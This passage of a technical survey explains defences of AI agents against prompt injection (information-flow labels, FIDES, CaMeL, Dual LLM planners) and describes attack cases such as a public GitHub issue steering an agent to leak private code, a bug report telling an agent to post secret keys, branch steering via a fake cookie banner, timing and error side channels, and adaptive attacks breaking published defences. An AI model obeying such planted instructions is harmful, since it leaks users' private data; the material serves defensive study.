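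Suppose a buyer asks an assistant to reply to a supplier, and the supplier's email contains an instruction to include the other suppliers' prices. The assistant needs permission to email this supplier. A rule can fix the recipient, but it has to leave the text of the email unrestricted, as with the Slack message in Progent's example. If the assistant can also read the other suppliers' quotes, every step of the leak is permitted.

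Narrower permissions would prevent this leak if the assistant didn't need the other suppliers' quotes. But the buyer might want it to compare all the offers and then tell the supplier whether theirs was the best. That task requires permission to read the other quotes and to reply to the supplier, and removing either would prevent the legitimate reply as well as the leak.

Permissions can also specify which data may go to whom. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that lets a user allow an airline to receive a passport number without allowing anyone else to. If the user later asks the agent to email the airline's check-in confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and asks the user before sending it, unless the user has already decided whether the friend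 may have the number.

GAAP blocked every data-disclosure attack in the researchers' tests but reduced task success by up to 10%. It protects only data confidentiality, so a hijacked agent could still cancel the flight. GAAP needs information-flow labels as well as permissions, because it must track data from its source through each step to determine what an outgoing message might reveal.

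## Labelling data and checking the labels before each action

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it. Software copies the labels onto anything made from that data and checks them before each action. In the supplier example, the assistant's reply would carry the restrictions on the other suppliers' quotes. The software could therefore stop the reply even though the assistant is allowed to read quotes and send email.

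The theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which dealt with computers that many people shared. Most access controls of the time let a program that could open a secret file copy it into a public one, and an agent's permissions have the same gap. Denning separated the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and argued that a practical system has to control both.

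### Denning's lattice

In Denning's model, every file, variable and user has a security class, which people now usually call a label. Let $\ell(x)$ be the label of $x$, and let $A \sqsubseteq B$ mean that information labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$. If a program computes something from $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and stores it in $b$, the flow is secure only if

$$\ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n) \sqsubseteq \ell(b)$$

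The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the least upper bound, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every source's label. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places cleared for both. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which any two have both a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

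Denning derives this rule from the need for consistency. If a result could have a less restrictive label than one of its sources, a program could release a secret number by adding zero to it. If the label were more restrictive than the least upper bound, the rule could forbid a program from combining two facts in a place that is already allowed to hold both.

### Biba's integrity rule

Denning's examples are about keeping data secret, but defending against injected instructions means controlling what gets in. Ken Biba addressed this problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs need to read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements,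 so Biba gave programs and data a separate integrity level.

Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that, of the several policies Biba proposed, only "strict integrity" had much lasting influence. Under this policy, a program $s$ may read a piece of data $o$ only if $i(s) \leq i(o)$ and write to it only if $i(o) \leq i(s)$, where $i$ is the integrity level. A program therefore can't read data that is less trusted than it is, or alter data that is more trusted.

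Under another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read:

$$i'(s) = \min\big(i(s), i(o)\big)$$

MITRE found that the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program that read one low-integrity source could lose the right to change files it needed for its job, and it had to be restarted to recover. The policy has become useful again with AI agents. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, so a strict integrity policy would stop it from working at all. The low-water mark policy lets the assistant read them and then limits what it may do.

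### Labels for an agent's context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be "public", "secret" or a list of the people who may read the data.

Both kinds follow Denning's rule for combining labels. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two documents may be read only by people who could read both, so the software takes the intersection of their lists of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

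Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but it can't reliably tell which parts of the context a language model used to produce its output. FIDES therefore assumes by default that everything in the context influenced the output, and gives the output the least upper bound of all the labels in the context. After the agent reads one stranger's email, its next tool call counts as untrusted even if the model ignored the email. This is safe, but the labels can spread further than they need to.

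### The two policies

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call the two basic policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

The trusted action policy allows a consequential tool call only if the agent generated it in a trusted context. Any arguments that matter for security, such as the account receiving a payment, must be trusted too. The agent can still read a malicious email, but from then on the software blocks deletions, payments and other consequential calls, whatever the model outputs.

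Permitted flow allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data. If $R$ is the set of people who will receive the data and $S$ the set of people allowed to read it, the condition is

$$R \subseteq S$$

Costa and colleagues point out that permitted flow limits the effect of an injection, because the hijacked agent can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to have it. The policy doesn't prevent the injection from taking control, so the agent could still send a misleading message to a colleague, or delete files if no other policy covers deletion.

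A designer can require each call to a tool that sends data to satisfy both policies, or accept a call that satisfies either one. Requiring both is safer. Accepting either lets the agent share restricted data when the request comes from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it.

### An email and a GitHub issue

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through a case with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Without safeguards, the agent might give Marco the figures from Priya's email, trying to be helpful.

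Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes gets the label

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco isn't in that set, so the software won't let the agent send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply by itself. The check uses only the label, so it would also stop a reply that just told Marco to wait for the official announcement.

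Similarly, in the supplier example, if only the buyer and the supplier who sent a quote may read it, then only the buyer may read a reply based on all the quotes. The software would block a list of competitors' prices, but it would also block the harmless sentence "yours was the best offer".

Microsoft's other example does have an attacker, and follows an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A company has a public and a private code repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss software. An outsider opens an issue (a public report or request) in the public repository, asking for information from the private one to be posted as a comment. An employee's coding agent, which can read both repositories, picks up the issue.

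The issue is labelled public and untrusted, and the code in the private repository is labelled private. Once the agent has read both, its context is labelled untrusted and private, and a policy prevents an agent with that combination from posting anywhere public. The agent has access to all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, but the software stops it from using them together. It can still work unattended on either the public or the private repository alone.

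This policy is designed to prevent leaks. It still lets an agent that has read only the public issue post a public comment, so the outsider could get it to post something false or embarrassing. Preventing that would require the trusted-action policy, which would also stop the agent from answering any stranger's issue without approval.

### Endorsement and declassification

Labels can only become more restrictive as data combines, so a system without exceptions would soon block a lot of legitimate work. Endorsement makes a controlled exception for integrity by treating chosen untrusted data as trusted. Declassification does the same for confidentiality by releasing chosen secret data to people who couldn't read it before. Telling a supplier that its offer was the best is a declassification because it reveals a little about the other quotes.

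An injection must not be able to make the agent mark a malicious email as trusted, which would defeat the trusted-action policy, or release a document to people outside its list of readers. These decisions must therefore come from a person, a fixed rule, or an agent whose context contains nothing untrusted. Researchers call this last condition robust declassification.

Kolluri and colleagues let an agent ask its user to endorse a particular piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. Without endorsement, the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, that one decision is enough. But endorsing the email by mistake is worse than approving a single action by mistake, because the software then allows any action based on the email, which could contain hidden instructions.

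The researchers decided against an equivalent option for declassification. Whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so they have the user approve each message instead of permanently removing the restriction from the data.

Costa and colleagues describe a fixed rule that limits how much an endorsement can let through. Their labels can also record a value's type, such as free text or a yes-or-no answer. A policy might allow an agent to act on a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. The attacker can still make the answer wrong. If the question is whether the email contains a meeting request, a wrong answer probably means an unwanted calendar entry, but the same rule would be a poor way to decide whether to pay an invoice.

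### How labels travel between tools

A label has to stay attached to the data from the tool that supplies it to the software that checks the next action. Microsoft's prototypes put labels in a metadata field that the Model Context Protocol already provides in tool calls and results. Software that doesn't support the labels can ignore them and work as before, but without the protection.

A label can cover a whole request or just one part of it. In one example, a request to post a Teams message is untrusted and public overall, while the text of the message is trusted and only two people may read it. The server that provides a tool can also supply a policy for it. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams applies these tests in order:

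1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members, and allow the message if all of them may read the text.
3. If some of them may not, ask the user and identify who would gain access.

The sample policy is a form of robust declassification, because it lets the agent release data in a trusted context but prevents an injection from causing a release. The policy therefore wouldn't catch an honest mistake by the model in a trusted context. For example, if Alex's company labelled all internal email as trusted and applied the same policy to email, the agent could send Marco the sales figures. Catching that mistake requires running the permitted-flow check in every context.

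Few tools supply labels so far. Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and existing servers and adds labels and policies. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests an alternative that takes less work, based on the descriptions that some tools already carry. For example, the software could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, but allow a tool that reads from the open web only if its arguments are public, since web requests can leak data.

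### The 2026 prototypes

GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol can now attach labels to its results if the user turns the feature on. The labelling code, published as *ifc* (2026), had four rules in its release of 18 May. A later version, *Package ifc*, has 17, including these:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
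| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Private |
| Published release in a public repository | Trusted | Public |
| List of a repository's collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| Security alert | Untrusted | Private |

The reasons are specific to GitHub. Outsiders can get text into a public repository's files by proposing changes, but only people with write access can publish a release. Security alerts are private even for public repositories, but they can quote text that an attacker wrote. The developers' descriptions differ on whether issues in private repositories count as trusted; Microsoft says they do.

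A search result that covers several repositories gets a single label, which is private if any of the repositories is private. *Package ifc* explains that once the items are together in the agent's context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. The package only supplies labels, so other software has to enforce the policies.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line, has an experimental setting that labels data and checks the labels before each action. It keeps one label for the agent's whole context and updates it after every tool result, which is close to Biba's low-water mark. When a call would break a policy, it shows the user a dialog. The setting covers only some of the GitHub server's tools, and no other servers.

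Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has included a version of FIDES since May. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a comment, and the model follows them. The software lets the agent read the file but marks the agent's context as private from then on. It then blocks the agent from posting the comment because the comment would be public. If the report had contained an instruction to change a file, the software would have blocked the change because the instruction came from an untrusted source.

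Microsoft calls this release experimental and lists several gaps. A tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination, so one oversight can remove the protection unnoticed. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Approval prompts show the tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full history behind it. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions, and the second model that reads this text can answer only one question at a time.

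GitHub takes a different approach in Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents automatically on repositories. It filters out text below a chosen trust level before the agent sees it, much as Biba's strict integrity policy forbids reading less trusted data. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes trust levels that depend on who wrote the text and whether one of the project's maintainers has accepted it. In public repositories, the agent by default sees only text from the project's members and other approved sources, along with changes already merged into the project. Private repositories have no filter by default.

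A maintainer can endorse an outsider's issue by adding a chosen tag or, if the project has enabled it, a thumbs-up. An outsider's thumbs-up doesn't count. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations treats the tag "triaged" as an endorsement. A project that uses a tag this way has to prevent agents that read outsiders' issues from adding it. Otherwise, an injection in an issue could cause an agent to endorse that issue.

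The filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block it. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that Noma Security disclosed an attack that caused such a leak, GitLost, on 6 July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments, the same combination as in Microsoft's example. Aident, which sells software for agents, recommends both restricting each workflow to its own repository and filtering what it reads.

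### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that their basic system can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any particular sequence of steps by the agent, and let $g$ be its combined effect on stored data. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets, written $d_1 =_{L} d_2$. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_{L} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{L} g(d_2)$$

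As long as the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets doesn't affect anything an outsider can see. The agent therefore can't copy a secret, or anything computed from it, into a public place. Like TACIT's compiler check, this protection also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

The property doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent takes. Denning called this an implicit flow and gave the example of a program that sets $b$ to 0 only if $a$ is 0. If $b$ started with another value, anyone who can see $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was 0, even though the program never copied $a$. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer data in a similar way. Timing and message length can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property that rules out implicit flows, but under it an agent essentially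 couldn't use any tool that writes to a public place after using one that might read a secret.

The guarantee also holds only if the labels on incoming data are correct and the policies express what the organisation wants. The user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the tools' code must all be trustworthy. Costa and colleagues also trust the planning model. They don't assume that it resists injections, but the trusted-action policy would not stop a model that misbehaved by itself in a trusted context. If the software asks a person instead of blocking a call, it guarantees only that every call either complies with the policy or has someone's approval.

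Keeping untrusted data from influencing consequential actions protects those actions, but a malicious email can still affect what the agent writes, for example by making a summary empty or misleading. Microsoft's claim that this approach "closes off prompt injection" is therefore true only of the actions. When Costa and colleagues tested their system with its policies switched on, no attack broke a policy, but the benchmark's automatic scoring counted a few attacks as successful. Some of these were calls that the software had blocked. Others were actions the policies allowed, such as harmless Slack messages, or changes to the wording of an answer.

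Answers to the user need particular care because they can leak data, as in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues' design can check policies before an answer, but by default it checks them only before tool calls and treats answers as harmless. That default, like Progent, would miss such a leak. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts that aren't on an approved list as public channels, but EchoLeak went through an approved host.

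## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

If one model does everything in an agent, labels soon become restrictive, because a single email from a stranger taints the whole context. Several designs avoid this by splitting the agent into two models. One chooses the actions and never reads text that an attacker could have written. The other reads that text and has no tools.

### The Dual LLM pattern

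The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model, which Willison assumes could "go rogue at any moment", processes untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller runs the tools and passes data around.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name, such as `$VAR1`. When the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The controller also withholds the summary from the privileged model, because a malicious email could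 cause the quarantined model to copy instructions into it.

Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on to the planning model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser design called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of that email but can't add another tool call.

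Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

The split wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak by itself. That attack needed only an answer containing an image address, and a quarantined model that reads a stranger's email alongside internal files could write one. Willison addresses this with a separate rule that a model that might mix untrusted text with private data must not produce outbound links or images.

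### How CaMeL runs a request

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the Dual LLM pattern. An attacker can't choose which tools the agent uses, but can influence the values passed to them. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds a check on those values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the researchers' example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

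The privileged model sees this request but not the notes. It writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type=EmailAddress)
title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, type=Text)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
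```

The program is in a restricted version of Python. It leaves out features that would make the program harder to analyse, such as functions that the program defines for itself, as Odersky and colleagues note. An interpreter built for CaMeL, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and tags them. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
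2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title. The interpreter stores both as variables and records that they came from the notes.
3. It fetches the document with that title and tags it with its permitted readers.
4. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

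Suppose the policy allows the email only if the recipient has permission to read the document. If the notes are genuine and the document is already shared with Bob, the system sends the email. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the policy blocks the email because the attacker doesn't have permission to read the document.

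In a similar example, Willison's policy lets the assistant email a known address without asking but requires the user to approve an unknown one. Either way, the policy needs information from outside the notes, because Bob's real address and the attacker's would both be tagged with the notes as their source.

### What an injection can and can't change

With the policy based on permitted readers, instructions planted in the meeting notes would have these effects:

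| Attacker's aim | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | None, because the plan contains no deletion |
| Send a second email | None, because the plan sends only one |
| Send the document to the attacker | The address changes, and the policy blocks the email unless the attacker may read the document |
| Send Bob the wrong document | The title changes, and the email goes out if Bob may read that document |

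*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that explain these results. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone fixes which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. The split between the two models guarantees this. Data-flow security means untrusted data can't manipulate the values in those calls or the values that decide between branches of the plan. This second property requires tags and policies, and is only as good as the policies.

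In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves how much the tags add in a small example. An agent reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker. The quarantined model writes a reply based on both, and the agent sends it to the attacker. Without tags, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, and the agent then leaks them in an email that was already part of the plan. With tags, the reply counts as private because one of its inputs was private, so the software refuses to send it, even if it reveals nothing from the notes. The computer-checked proof covers anything the quarantined model might do.

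Writing the plan in advance has other advantages. The company that provides the privileged model never sees the user's files, and the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer. Software can also inspect the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for agents that help security teams. One of their rules lets an agent disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. If a plan leaves out the approval, their checker finds the path that breaks the rule and has the planner repair it. CaMeL alone would catch the problem only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation.

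CaMeL's guarantee depends on the planner's instructions coming from someone the system trusts. That condition can fail when one agent gives work to another. If the first agent includes a value from a tool in its written instructions, the second agent's planner will read text that an attacker may have influenced. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an extension that passes such values separately, as variables with their tags attached.

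### FIDES and its hidden variables

FIDES, Microsoft's label-based system, plans one action at a time. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label on each part with the label on the planner's context. It shows the planner any part that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive, and puts the rest into variables. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might see the dates but not the subjects or the text.

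The planner can still use a hidden value by passing the name of the variable that holds it to a tool. Suppose the user asks it to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into a variable and passes that variable to the messaging tool without reading it. A policy can allow untrusted text in the message but require the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable.

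The planner in FIDES, unlike the one in CaMeL, can also read the text stored in a variable. The text then enters the planner's context, and the context takes on the text's label. If the text is untrusted, the trusted-action policy blocks later consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues switched the policies off and ran the same attacks on three GPT-4o planners to measure the effect of hiding text. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary planner, 21 against FIDES and none against a version that couldn't open variables or question a quarantined model about them. The 21 succeeded because FIDES could still open an untrusted variable and carry on. With the policies on, none succeeded, so an agent that is allowed to look at untrusted text still needs policies.

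Hiding text can also lead the planner to act on incomplete information. In one test, a user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the transaction's description was hidden in a variable. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. This broke no policy, because the decision relied only on trusted data. It also completed the task, but the guess could have been wrong.

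### Letting a little information through

The planner often needs only a small fact from a hidden document. FIDES can get it through constrained decoding, which restricts the quarantined model to a required format as it generates output. If the format is "yes or no", the model can't output anything else.

FIDES ranks these formats by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

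A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and three for a choice among eight options. Free text has no fixed limit and can contain new instructions.

Costa and colleagues use this to handle a request to check the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
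2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and can output only yes or no.
3. The planner opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, a quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar without reading it.

The planner can act on the opened answer if the policy endorses yes-or-no answers, but the policy must also allow untrusted details in a calendar entry. An attacker can only get the planner to create an event.

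The protection depends on which options the planner offers. Costa and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. An attacker who writes the email may be able to pick any of these, so the list should contain only actions that the user would let a stranger trigger, unless another check follows. The protection also depends on the number of questions, because many small answers can add up to a lot of information.

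Costa and colleagues didn't test constrained outputs because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well this feature works in practice.

### Tasks whose next step depends on a document

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data say. Let $D$ be the possible states of the data and $S(d)$ the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are in state $d$. The task is data-independent if

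$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can refer to the emails and the summary by name. Creating a calendar event only if someone asked for a meeting is data-dependent. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent, but about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

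A CaMeL program can contain branches and use a tool's result to choose between them, but the planner has to write every branch before it knows the result. Kolluri and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what tools return, whereas FIDES can look at the results.

| Task | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise three emails and send the summary | Writes all the steps in advance | Passes the emails and summary as variables |
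| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | Writes a branch for "yes" and one for "no" | Opens a yes-or-no answer, then chooses the next step |
| Carry out a to-do list in an email | Can handle only the kinds of item it foresaw | Opens the email, then needs the user's endorsement or approval for consequential actions |

The to-do list is the hardest case because the user wants the agent to take instructions from the document. No system can let the agent follow those instructions freely and also keep them from determining its actions. FIDES is more flexible here, but for consequential actions that flexibility depends on a person making the decision.

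Foerster and colleagues tested how well a planner can anticipate what might happen by applying CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for situations such as a cookie banner or a page that hasn't loaded. These plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The agents completed many tasks this way, so some tasks that seem to require watching the screen can be planned in advance.

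It also gave attackers more branches to choose from. In an attack that the researchers call branch steering, a web advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's site, even though the attacker hasn't added anything to the plan. This would be hard to catch with a policy, because the same click can close a banner or open a malicious page, whereas a call to an email tool specifies its recipient. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found, but their attacks got past both defences.

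### Leaks through decisions, errors and timing

CaMeL's tags follow data from one value to another, so, like the labels in FIDES, they can miss implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of steps reveals a secret. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper itself demonstrates side channels in the design, which leak information through behaviour that outsiders can observe.

Dongol describes an agent whose plan sends one of two fixed messages, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are public, so either passes the tag check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the attacker then learns something about the notes by seeing which message arrives. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this. It also tags what happens inside a branch with the sources of the value that selected that branch.

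Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that tracking branches in this way still misses some leaks. Suppose a secret determines whether a program changes some other value. If the program makes the change, CaMeL tags the new value as secret. If it skips the change, the interpreter has no new result to tag, so the old value keeps its public tag, even though seeing it unchanged reveals the secret.

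Errors can leak information in a similar way. Whether a policy blocks a run may depend on a secret, so an outsider who can tell that the run failed may learn one bit about it. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Repeated runs could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

Refused requests can also leak information. In Dongol's example with the private reply, an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests can learn about the notes even though the reply is never sent. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in that case. A detailed error message or a shared log can therefore undo some of the refusal's protection.

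Timing can reveal a secret even when every message is authorised. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and the software allows one email with that text. An attacker injects an instruction to send a piece of private data first. The software allows this only if the private data match the approved reply. If they do, the reply goes out one step early, so an attacker who can see when the email is sent learns whether the two match.

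Garby and colleagues consider it defensible that FIDES accepts implicit flows, but argue that such exceptions make a system hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell an intended release from a leak through the same exception. They also note that FIDES's proof covers one particular agent loop, and that CaMeL has no comparable proof for the programs its planner writes. They built a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every exception to the integrity rules is an explicit instruction. Their computer-checked proof covers any program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, but it doesn't rule out a secret affecting whether a run finishes.

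Stealing a whole mailbox through most of these channels would be far slower than through the direct leak in EchoLeak. They are more useful for stealing a short secret, such as a login code, or learning a single valuable fact, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

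## Whether the defences hold against attackers who adapt

Supporters of trained models and automatic checkers can cite attack success rates close to zero. Supporters of enforced policies reply that those rates only cover attacks somebody has already thought of. The two sides disagree about how well a low rate on a fixed test predicts how a defence will hold against an attacker who keeps trying.

In a static test, the testers choose the attacks in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Static tests work well for finding ordinary software bugs, because those bugs don't change in response to a fix.

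### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some were built to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model, but most were meant to stop prompt injection.

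In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposed some texts, tested them on the defended system, and used the most promising ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The automated attacks succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

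| Defence against injection | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
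| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The detectors failed partly because many of the successful texts didn't look harmful, much like the EchoLeak email. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

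The researchers wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the search program the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. These figures therefore don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would work.

The results are also weaker evidence about the newest models than about the defences in the table. Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of the trained defences on training with attacks collected beforehand. They write that in image recognition, training has made models robust only when the attacks kept improving during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI trains models against GPT-Red in roughly this way, so MetaSecAlign's failure alone is not a reason to dismiss OpenAI's results. But the models still need testing against attackers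 unlike GPT-Red.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another contest, which Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, emphasises in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants successfully attacked every model at least once.

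In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. This made the task harder, but participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in one turn.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but over about 12,000 attempts participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, whereas they should have become rarer if participants had been running out of ideas.

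After the competition, the researchers tried a sample of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. An attack that breaks the strongest model will probably also work on many others.

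### Newer models and newer attacks

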